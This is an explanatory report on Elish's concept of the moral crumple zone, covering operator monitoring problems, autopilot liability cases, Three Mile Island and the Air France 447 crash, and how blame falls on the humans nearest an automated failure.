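# Moral crumple zones and the blame placed on operators of automated systems

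## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the moral or legal blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash and absorbs the force, protecting the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, reversed the image to describe people who absorb the blame while the technology's reputation is protected. In the accidents she studied, the pilot or control-room worker nearest the failure came to look like the faulty part.

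Madeleine Clare Elish is a cultural anthropologist with a doctorate from Columbia University. She did fieldwork in commercial aviation, the Air Force and the driverless-car industry, and co-founded the AI on the Ground programme at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute. She has since moved to Google, and Data & Society's profile, *Madeleine Clare Elish*, lists her as a head of evaluations at Google DeepMind.

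### Testing a case against the definition

The definition makes three claims about an accident, and a reader can check each of them against the record.

- The operator, meaning the person nearest the system when it failed, had limited control over it. The evidence lies in what the displays showed, how much time passed between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and what the operator had the authority to do.
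- The blame exceeded that control. Here one compares headlines, charges and verdicts with what investigators found out about the causes.
- The blame shielded a system or an organisation. The machine kept its reputation for soundness, or the people who designed, bought and managed it escaped scrutiny.

A case must meet all three criteria. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while the technicians at the controls had no way of knowing. Elish does not count it as a moral crumple zone, because the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer and the press described a computer mistake.

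An operator with limited control may still deserve part of the blame. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone when people assign more responsibility than the operator's control, knowledge and conduct justify. This report calls that error misattribution.

Elish writes that the human becomes the component that absorbs the blame "accidentally or intentionally". A company could write its manuals so that the operator is always at fault. But the same result can come about without a plan if engineers add a supervisor as a sincere safety measure, a rule then puts the supervisor in charge, and reporters look for whoever was there after an accident. Elish therefore holds that the term means more than "scapegoat", since somebody has to pick a scapegoat. She claims that the division of work between human and machine already steers blame towards the operator.

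### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about operators often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. An invented example helps to separate them. A machine at a town's waterworks adds chlorine to the drinking water, and it fails about once a year. At night one worker, Ruth, watches it from the control room. Her job description requires her to stop the machine if the dose climbs too high. At three one morning, a sensor sticks and the machine starts adding too much chlorine. The alarm relies on the same sensor, so it stays silent. The only sign of trouble is a gauge on a second screen, which Ruth notices after fifty minutes. By breakfast several hundred people are ill.

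A person is causally responsible for an accident if their acts or omissions made a difference to it. Ruth was, because some people would have been spared if she had looked at the gauge earlier. So were the engineer who wired the alarm to the sensor and the manager who refused to pay for a spare. Any serious accident has many causes, so being causally responsible for one does little to establish that a person is to blame.

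Role responsibility means the duties that come with a post. Stopping the machine that night was Ruth's duty alone. She had that duty before anything went wrong, but having it doesn't mean that a person in her position could carry it out.

Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she could control, what she knew and how she behaved. She deserves little blame if she was awake and doing her rounds, and a good deal more if she had gone to sleep in her car. Even then, her lapse would not excuse the engineer's or the manager's.

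Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or court assigns, and it can differ from all of these. Ruth's employer might have to pay the damages while Ruth alone faces a criminal charge. A prosecutor can read her job description to a jury in a minute, but explaining the alarm wiring takes an expert witness and much more time.

People create a moral crumple zone when they infer moral or legal responsibility directly from causal and role responsibility. They reason that it was the operator's job to prevent the harm and she didn't, so it was her fault, without asking what anyone could have done in her place. Elish mainly studied how the American press and official reports assign blame. She set aside theories of legal liability, though she expects public perceptions to influence the law. Philosophers have the converse worry of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person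 meets the conditions for being responsible.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an automated system's action, or can change it, before it takes effect. If Ruth were in the loop, the chlorine machine would propose each dose and wait for her to press a key. She is instead on the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while she watches and may intervene. Real systems vary more than these two categories suggest. Elish cites a framework from 2000 with ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input.

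Both arrangements reassure people. In the abstract of a 2016 conference talk (University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*), Elish described a prevailing rhetoric in which having a human in the loop guarantees that human judgment can always overrule the automation. That depends on how well people do this kind of work, which psychologists had reasons to doubt long before anyone wrote about moral crumple zones.

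### Why people monitor automation badly

Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and flight decks in the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers then leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on the operators its designers distrusted.

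Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and Ruth's shift lasts eight hours. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log helps less than managers hope, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

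Having the operator approve each decision in advance does not solve the problem. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far the operator's judgment can be relied on. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people whose work has become both very boring and very responsible.

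Her argument still holds up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. A later comment, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), cautions against seeing the human only as the weak part. It argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own remedies would work without people who adapt.

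#### Automation complacency

Monitoring fails partly because people get bored and partly because they trust the system. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual test, which is that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than a sound standard requires and performs worse as a result.

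Complacency is close to good sense. If Ruth and her colleagues on the other shifts looked at the gauge every five minutes, they would look about 105,000 times in a year for a single fault, and they would learn from every uneventful look that looking is a waste of effort. Anyone with other work to do will shift their attention to it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance, and their results fit this account. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is slightly at odds with the half-hour limit, and it suggests that fading vigilance and complacency are separate problems, and that competing work is the main trigger for complacency.

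People can become worse at monitoring a machine as it becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail only once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of any error.

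A recent example comes from breast screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI system. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had its prompts. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, since the study was small and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors. But if people relax as a system becomes more reliable, errors could be harder to catch in a real clinic, where they are rarer.

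#### Loss of skill

If Ruth does see the gauge, she has to run by hand a process that the machine has been running. Bainbridge expected operators in this position to have lost some of their manual skill and some of their knowledge of how the process behaves. Without a sense of how far to move a setting and when, an operator overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then cannot tell whether the fault or her own adjustments are causing the swings. People build up knowledge of the process through practice and retrieve it less easily the less they use it. The operators of 1983 had often run their plants manually before the automation arrived, and Bainbridge noted a concern that they were relying on old skills that their successors would never acquire.

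Later evidence supports her more on the loss of knowledge than on the loss of manual skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two of them practised flying with all the aids off. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were off the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw instrument readings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse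 on the thinking tasks, so following the flight closely may help pilots keep these skills even when they use automation.

Studies of colonoscopies on real patients conflict on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no loss of skill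 after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may be real but temporary. That is somewhat reassuring for medical training, but less so for Ruth, who, like the Polish doctors, has to perform unaided during a long period of relying on the machine.

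#### The handoff problem

The last difficulty is time. The handoff problem is the difficulty of taking over control safely, at short notice, from an automated system. Bainbridge explained that someone running a plant by hand builds up predictions and half-made decisions about what it will do next, and that this takes a while. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Ruth has been in the room since ten o'clock, but the machine has been in control, so at ten to four she has to build up those predictions and decisions almost from nothing.

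Some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over, which leaves the driver only seconds to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these cars and measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. It reports an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of drivers who need far more time than the rest. These drivers matter most here, because a warning timed for the average driver doesn't give them long enough to take over.

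Some cars give the driver even less time. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles drifted out of lane about half a second after warning the driver. After taking the wheel, the driver still has to deal with whatever caused the system to hand over control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions drivers who braked but then did nothing else to avoid the collision.

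Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as drivers get more warning, then worsen once the warning comes needlessly early. An early request to take over can seem like a false alarm. Bainbridge thought human takeover was not a solution for failures that unfold within a few seconds. A process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and engineers should not build the process if they cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

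## Blame and automation before the concept, from early autopilots to Three Mile Island

When Bainbridge published her paper in 1983, American judges and accident investigators had already spent decades deciding whom to blame when automated machinery failed. Most of the early record comes from aviation. Lawrence Sperry's automatic pilot first flew successfully in 1913, and within a few years a newspaper announced a device that made aircraft "foolproof". In 1947 an American military plane crossed the Atlantic under the control of a programme on punched cards. According to *Time* magazine, most of the crew had little to do, so they played cards and read books.

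In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) compared this enthusiasm with what happened in court. They found that as autopilots did more of the flying, liability stayed with the airlines and especially the pilots, rather than shifting to the autopilots' designers.

### Autopilots in court

Lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s, when the devices were becoming standard equipment. Many concerned how a pilot had used the autopilot. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), as Elish and Hwang summarise it, a small plane crashed after its pilot tried to land in the wake of a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers. The court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In 1981, another court similarly blamed a pilot who flew into cloud without using the autopilot and went into a spiral. An autopilot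 could therefore add to a pilot's liability, because a court could fault the pilot for leaving it off.

Plaintiffs who sued the makers of cockpit equipment struggled in court. In December 1959 an Allegheny Airlines plane hit a mountain near Williamsport, Pennsylvania, killing all but one of the passengers. Plaintiffs suing over the deaths of the pilot and three other crew members argued that somebody in the cockpit had accidentally pressed a button that reset the compass. Pressing it while the plane was banking would make the compass give false readings for a while. The plaintiffs said that Bendix, which had designed the compass system, should have put a guard on the button.

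In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1962), the United States District Court for Maryland ruled for Bendix, the designer, without a trial. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that someone had pressed the button and that Bendix had been negligent, but he held that two later acts of negligence had "superseded" Bendix's. One was by whoever built the switch without a guard, which was not Bendix, and the other was by whoever pressed it. Bendix's manual had warned about accidental presses, and the judge inferred that a qualified crew must have understood the danger. He added that the design did include a guard of sorts, a lamp that lit for five to fifteen seconds after a press.

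Elish and Hwang describe this as a case about an autopilot switch, but the switch belonged to the compass. The case still shows how a court could move blame from a designer to an operator. If the designer had foreseen a slip and warned about it, the court could hold the operator responsible, even if a metal ring around the button would have prevented the slip. But the plaintiffs might well have lost under a rule more favorable to them, because they could not prove that anyone had pressed the button, and the judge called their claim too speculative.

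By contrast, the best-documented case of an actual autopilot failure led a passenger, Marion Nelson, to sue the airline. In March 1961, Nelson's American Airlines flight from Los Angeles was levelling off at about 27,000 feet when the autopilot pushed the nose down. The copilot disengaged it immediately, but the movement injured Nelson and other passengers in the rear. The autopilot had given trouble the day before, and mechanics had replaced a component without knowing the cause.

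In *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1968), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's ruling for the airline. Nobody in the case shifted the blame to the pilots, and the court accepted that the crew had handled the plane properly. But the airline had called no mechanics to testify, so it had not ruled out careless maintenance. Elish and Hwang report that a jury decided the case, and they offer it as an example of strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. There was no jury, and the appeal judges refused to consider strict liability because the Nelsons had not raised it at trial.

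A handful of cases cannot establish a general pattern, and Elish and Hwang call the early ones mixed. In another case they mention, an appeals court upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer over a malfunctioning autopilot. Experts in aviation law told them that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers. One reason is that crashes destroy most of the evidence, and a fault is harder to prove in an electrical component than in a mechanical part. These problems of proof would protect manufacturers even if judges were not inclined to blame pilots.

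### The pilot in command

The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes one pilot on each flight "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang conclude from the cases that a pilot is generally responsible whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it incorrectly or makes a mistake because it gave him false information. Courts make exceptions when a plaintiff proves that a manufacturer was at fault or sold a defective product.

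Such a rule makes sense because a crew needs to know who decides, especially when there is no time to discuss it. The same regulation also lets the pilot in command break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and it would be strange to give someone that much power without holding them responsible for how they use it. *Who's the boss*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, compares the pilot's authority to that of ship's captains in the days of sail.

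*The Pilot in Command and the FARS* (Speciale and Venhuizen, 2007) describes an incident in which two pilots had not agreed who was in command. A pilot named Thomas and his employee were taking turns flying a twin-engined plane. The employee lowered the landing gear handle, but the wheels did not come down, and Thomas noticed only as they were about to touch the runway. The propeller and antennae hit the ground before the employee climbed away. Thomas said he had brought the employee along to be the pilot in command, while the employee thought Thomas was. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a fifteen-day suspension of Thomas's licence. It observed that two pilots should agree on their duties before a flight.

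The rule also gives pilots more reason to keep watching the autopilot, because switching it on does not transfer the blame to its maker. A New Jersey court reasoned similarly in 1969, when a motorist, Milton Packin, contested a speeding ticket by arguing that the cruise control had been driving. Elish and Hwang quote the court's answer that public safety does not allow a motorist to avoid his obligations "by delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device".

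This argument applies better to complacency than to the other problems of monitoring. A pilot who fears losing a licence may well let other work distract them less from the instruments. But fear of blame can't give the pilot more time to react, or make a display show information it wasn't built to show.

Under federal guidance from 2011, an autopilot for small aircraft must leave the pilot able to recover from a malfunction after a delay of only three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching a runway. The delay is measured from when the pilot recognises the problem, so it excludes the time spent working out that something is wrong. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

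#### How strictly the rule applies

Speciale and Venhuizen examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rule when it fines pilots or suspends their licences. They found three recognised exceptions to the rule, whose wording suggests that the pilot in command answers for everything. The exceptions cover emergencies, errors by air traffic controllers and reasonable reliance on another crew member.

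The NTSB has narrowed the exception for captains who rely on a colleague. In 1973 it accepted that flying had grown too complex for a captain to check everything a colleague told him. Under a test it adopted in 1992, a captain escapes blame only if the task belonged to someone else, the captain had no separate duty or ability to check it, and nothing gave the captain reason to doubt the colleague. Speciale and Venhuizen worry that this undermines the FAA's own efforts to get crews to share work and speak up, since captains who are held responsible for their colleagues' mistakes have a reason not to trust them.

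The test concerns reliance on people. If the NTSB applied it to reliance on an autopilot, a pilot would probably have trouble meeting it, because a pilot can usually check the autopilot's actions against the instruments. The test does not obviously account for whether anyone could be expected to do so continuously for eight hours.

Some decisions do appear to misplace blame, even when no automation is involved. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1999, a Northwest Airlines pilot thought an instruction meant for another plane was for his. He read it back over the radio, as pilots are supposed to do so that the controller can correct mistakes. The other pilot was transmitting at the same moment, so the controller never heard the readback. The NTSB dismissed the FAA's charge against him because he had done all he could, but the appeals court sided with the FAA, holding that the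 NTSB had to defer to the FAA's interpretation of its own rules.

The NTSB has been more forgiving about mechanical defects. It once held pilots responsible even for defects they could not have detected, but by the 1990s it was asking whether the pilot knew, or reasonably should have known, that the aircraft was unfit to fly. That standard is much closer to how people ordinarily judge whether someone deserves blame.

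### Lederer's objection to "pilot error"

Accident investigators had a related habit of blaming only the pilot for crashes that had several causes. Elish and Hwang describe a fatal crash in 1934 in which both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. The government's investigators gave the probable cause as pilot error, because the pilot had not tried to use the right fuel tank. Their report also noted that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the plane into service without finding out how much fuel it burned. Both failures had influenced the pilot's mistake.

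The form of these reports encouraged investigators to blame pilots. Peter Galison, a historian of science, traces the investigators' duty to name a "probable cause" for each accident to a 1938 law. An investigator who must pick a cause from a long chain of events will often find the pilot near the end of it.

Jerome Lederer objected to the category of "pilot error" in the magazine *Air Line Pilot* in 1974, arguing that it does not explain why an accident happened. As Elish and Hwang quote him, he wanted investigators to distinguish errors induced by the aircraft's design from those due to ignorance, deliberate bad practice, the environment, and psychological or social causes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Jerry Lederer* (2002), he had inspected Charles Lindbergh's plane the day before its Atlantic crossing, run the government bureau that investigated air accidents, founded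 the Flight Safety Foundation, and served as NASA's director of safety.

These categories would have changed the finding of 1934. Under them, a pilot misled by a faulty gauge has made an error that someone else could have prevented, and that label would have directed readers to the gauge. Lederer's scheme also left room for blame, with a separate category for pilots who deliberately ignore good practice. But it was still a list of kinds of pilot error, so an investigator using it would start with the pilot and consider the supervisors who never measured the fuel consumption only as an explanation for the pilot's mistake.

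Elish and Hwang present Lederer as an opponent of the NTSB's prevailing view. The disagreement was probably less sharp, because federal investigators already knew that aircraft design could lead pilots into error. According to *Management of Human Error by Design* (1987), the NTSB had published a thorough analysis called "Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error" in 1967. The NTSB still attributed most American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to the crew, though in the study that examined them, the researchers acknowledged that such accidents typically had other human, mechanical and environmental causes too.

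### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The reactor had begun commercial operation three months earlier. No deaths were directly attributed to the accident. Elish reconstructs the night from published histories and argues that the control-room operators became the moral crumple zone of the failed system.

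The reactor had two separate loops of water. The first carried heat from the core to the second, where it turned water into steam to drive a turbine. Water had to keep flowing through both loops. If the first loop could not carry away enough heat, the core would melt.

At four in the morning, two maintenance workers in the basement accidentally cut off the flow in the second loop while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor and turbine shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started within seconds. The operators upstairs had done nothing to cause this. The plant's managers knew more about the problem than the operators did, because the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks and the managers had chosen not to stop the reactor to fix it.

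A relief valve then opened to let pressure out of the first loop. It should have closed again, but it jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators had readings connected with the valve, but amid many alarms they took those readings for an effect of the trouble, when the open valve was a cause of it.

The backup pumps could not help because somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed after a routine test two days earlier. Elish writes that nothing in the control room indicated the position of these valves, but she may be mistaken. If the control panel did have lights for them, the operators could have discovered the fault sooner, and her case is weaker here than she suggests.

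Her strongest evidence is that the automatic system had information about the water level that the operators lacked. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water remained, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was connected to the pressure monitoring. That tank stayed full while the reactor was losing water.

So the operators believed there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Their decision was sensible given what they could see, but it was disastrous for the reactor. The core did not get enough cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

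In one sense the operators had a great deal of control, because they had the authority to override a safety system and used it. The accident would have been much smaller if they had left the pumps alone. Elish writes that they lacked both the information and the authority to put things right. The claim about information is more convincing, since they could stop the pumps but couldn't tell whether the reactor needed them. Three Mile Island counts as a case of limited control only if control includes that knowledge. It should, because someone who could see the true water level would have deserved far more blame for the same action.

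#### The headlines and the Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a report two months later, the Associated Press headline was "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". Elish points out that reporters relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the regulator, and two of these had their own conduct to defend.

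The Associated Press story was fairer than its headline and could have supported a different one. According to its first paragraph, the operators had mistakenly made the accident far worse because they "could not tell what was happening in the reactor". The end of the story added that control rooms were often badly designed and made abnormal events hard to understand.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Early on, its report stated that the equipment was good enough that, except for "human failures", the accident would have been "a minor incident". Elish takes this as a sign that even the official inquiry contrasted faulty people with sound technology. But the same report also criticised the design of the control room, the training of the operators and the management of the plant. It described a harmful "mindset" and "systemic"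 problems, and one of its central recommendations was more attention to how people and machines work together.

These findings are compatible if "human failures" covers everyone involved, including the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running with a troublesome pipe. In that sense, the commission's sentence compares people with equipment and does not single out the operators. Elish is right that the phrase invites a narrower reading, since "human error" in accident reports usually means the operator's error. But the commission gave readers good reason to reject that reading, and the press coverage is stronger evidence of misattributed blame than the Kemeny report is.

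The narrow version was still being repeated twenty years later, when the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not shut off the pumps. That is probably true as a causal claim, but it leaves out why they shut them off. It also credits the automatic system with a rescue that would have been needed only because a valve in the same plant had stuck open.

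It is less clear that blaming the operators protected the technology. Elish notes that the accident profoundly shaped the course of the American nuclear industry, and officials would probably not have investigated the design of control rooms if everyone had accepted that the machinery was sound. The operators took blame that belonged partly to designers, managers and regulators, but not enough to spare the industry, so Three Mile Island meets the definition's third criterion only partially at best.

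### Perrow's "normal accidents"

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more radical defence of the operators in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will sooner or later produce serious accidents because of how they are built. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack in between. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

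Three Mile Island fits this description well. A blocked pipe, a stuck valve, some closed valves and a misleading tank level were each manageable alone, but together they created a situation that the operators could not understand in the minutes they had. In Perrow's view, it is misguided to look for the person who made the fatal mistake, because a different crew would eventually have met some other unforeseen combination of problems.

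Several of the failures were ordinary, which is one reason to resist this conclusion. Elish reports that managers had told workers to test valves and record the tests in a way that cut corners and saved money, and had tolerated the clogging for weeks. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that the industry neglected valve maintenance and that regulators gave it too little attention. These problems could have been fixed without a theory of complex systems. Treating the accident as inevitable makes it hard to say what these people did wrong, so it excuses the managers along with the operators.

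Perrow could reply that fixing these faults might only have postponed an accident, but a plant that has a serious accident once in a thousand years is much better than one that has it after three months. Blame also depends on whether someone could have prevented the accident that happened, even if another might have followed. Elish draws on Perrow but also lists decisions that managers and designers could have made differently, and that list is more useful for deciding who was responsible. An instrument showing the true water level would have given the operators much less reason to turn off the pumps, even though the reactor would have remained just as complex and tightly coupled.

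## Air France 447, from the 2009 crash to the 2026 convictions

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Elish used the crash and Three Mile Island as the two main cases for her concept of the moral crumple zone. In both, much depends on what the operators could see and understand. French judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, the year her article came out, but an appeal court convicted both companies in May 2026.

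The fullest account of the flight is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. The BEA published it three years after the crash because searchers needed almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and bring up the flight recorders.

### The autopilot and the flight-control computers

Pitot probes, tubes on the outside of an airliner, help measure its speed by sensing the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each with a heater. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter the tubes faster than the heaters can clear them. The measured speed then drops sharply, even though the plane has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

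Two separate sets of computers on the A330 use these speeds. One runs the autopilot, which keeps the plane on the course and at the height the pilots have selected, and the autothrust, which manages the engines. The other, the flight-control computers, turns a pilot's side-stick movements into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail, following rules called control laws.

Under "normal law", the flight-control computers keep the plane within safe limits, so it will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, grows so large that it loses lift, whether or not the engines are running. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. If the computers lose reliable airspeed readings, they switch to "alternate law", which has fewer protections. On flight 447, the plane lost its stall protection and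 had only a stall warning.

Elish conflates the autopilot with the flight-control computers. She writes that the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's under normal law, and that alternate law gives the pilot primary control. But a pilot can fly by hand under either law, and the limits on the pilot come from the flight-control computers, which apply them even during manual flight. Within a few seconds, the crew lost both the autopilot and the protection that would have limited the effect of a pilot's mistake. If anything, this strengthens Elish's argument, because the pilots had to take over just as it became possible to stall the plane.

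### The last minutes

The captain, who was 58 and had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest at about 2:00 a.m. UTC. He left two copilots in the cockpit, one aged 37 with about 6,500 hours and the other aged 32 with about 2,900. The younger man was flying, and the captain had implicitly put him in charge, although his colleague had more than five times as many hours on this type of aircraft. They were at 35,000 feet, in cloud and slight turbulence. At 2:08 they turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar.

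At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The plane had been in the air for about three hours and forty minutes (Elish gives an hour and a half). The younger copilot said "I have the controls". The plane was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick left and pulled it back. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning, a synthetic voice followed by a sound like a cricket, came on briefly twice.

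Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". The flying pilot was swinging the stick from side to side to level the wings while also pulling it back, and he raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot read out error messages from the central display in no clear order, then noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

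By 2:10:36 the left-hand display was showing the correct speed again, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. The flying pilot's display may have been wrong for as long as 61 seconds, partly because his colleague, trying to help, had switched it to a different source just before the original source recovered.

The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set the engines to full power and kept pulling back on his stick. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other copilot took over the controls and pushed his stick to the left, but the flying pilot took the controls back almost at once. Neither could easily see what the other was doing with his stick.

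The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped. The plane was then at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning stopped because the sensors that measure the angle of attack need sufficient airflow. When all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle readings, so the stall warning cannot sound. (Elish attributes the rejection to the extreme angle itself.) When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning again.

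The stall warning's cut-off is terrible design, but it cannot explain how the plane came to stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a proper response. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. The cut-off may have mattered more at the start, when the drop in measured speeds shortened the first warnings. They should have lasted several seconds, and a warning that comes and goes is easier to dismiss as false.

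The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The nose was still 16 degrees up, and none of the three pilots had mentioned a stall.

### The BEA's explanation

The BEA summed up the accident as a sequence of six events. It begins with the disagreement between the measured speeds, probably due to ice. The other five are things that the crew did or failed to do:

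- they made control inputs that destabilised the plane;
- they did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure for that failure;
- they noticed the climb late and did not correct it enough;
- they did not recognise that a stall was approaching;
- they never worked out that they had stalled, and so never tried to recover.

After this list, the investigators gave reasons for the crew's behaviour, many of which trace back to decisions by engineers, managers and regulators. The list by itself would lead a reader to blame the pilots for the crash.

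The computers had detected that the measured speeds were wrong, but the central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. No instrument showed them the angle of attack. For 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, another alarm sounded.

The flight director, a pair of green crossbars that shows a pilot where to steer, may also have misled the pilots. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared automatically whenever enough data became valid. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The investigators thought the pilot at the controls had probably tried to follow the bars.

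Training had not prepared the copilots for this. Both had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but without a flood of messages. They had also practised responding to a stall warning, but at around 10,000 feet and knowing it was coming. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where a plane cruises much closer to the angle at which it stalls.

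#### How other crews had reacted

Earlier incidents are the best evidence on whether this crew was unusually bad, and they show that ignoring the first brief stall warnings was normal. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 cases to Airbus in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or its sister model, the A340, during cruise. The BEA studied incidents of this kind and found that almost every crew that heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant, and that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speeds.

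But those other crews had stayed close to their flight paths, while flight 447 climbed. The investigators found it fairly easy to understand why the pilot first pulled back on the stick. He was startled, and because the blocked probes also distorted the altitude reading, his display may have shown a loss of about 300 feet that he wanted to regain. They found it harder to understand why he kept pulling. They offered several possible reasons without choosing between them, including that trying to make sense of the situation left him little attention for flying.

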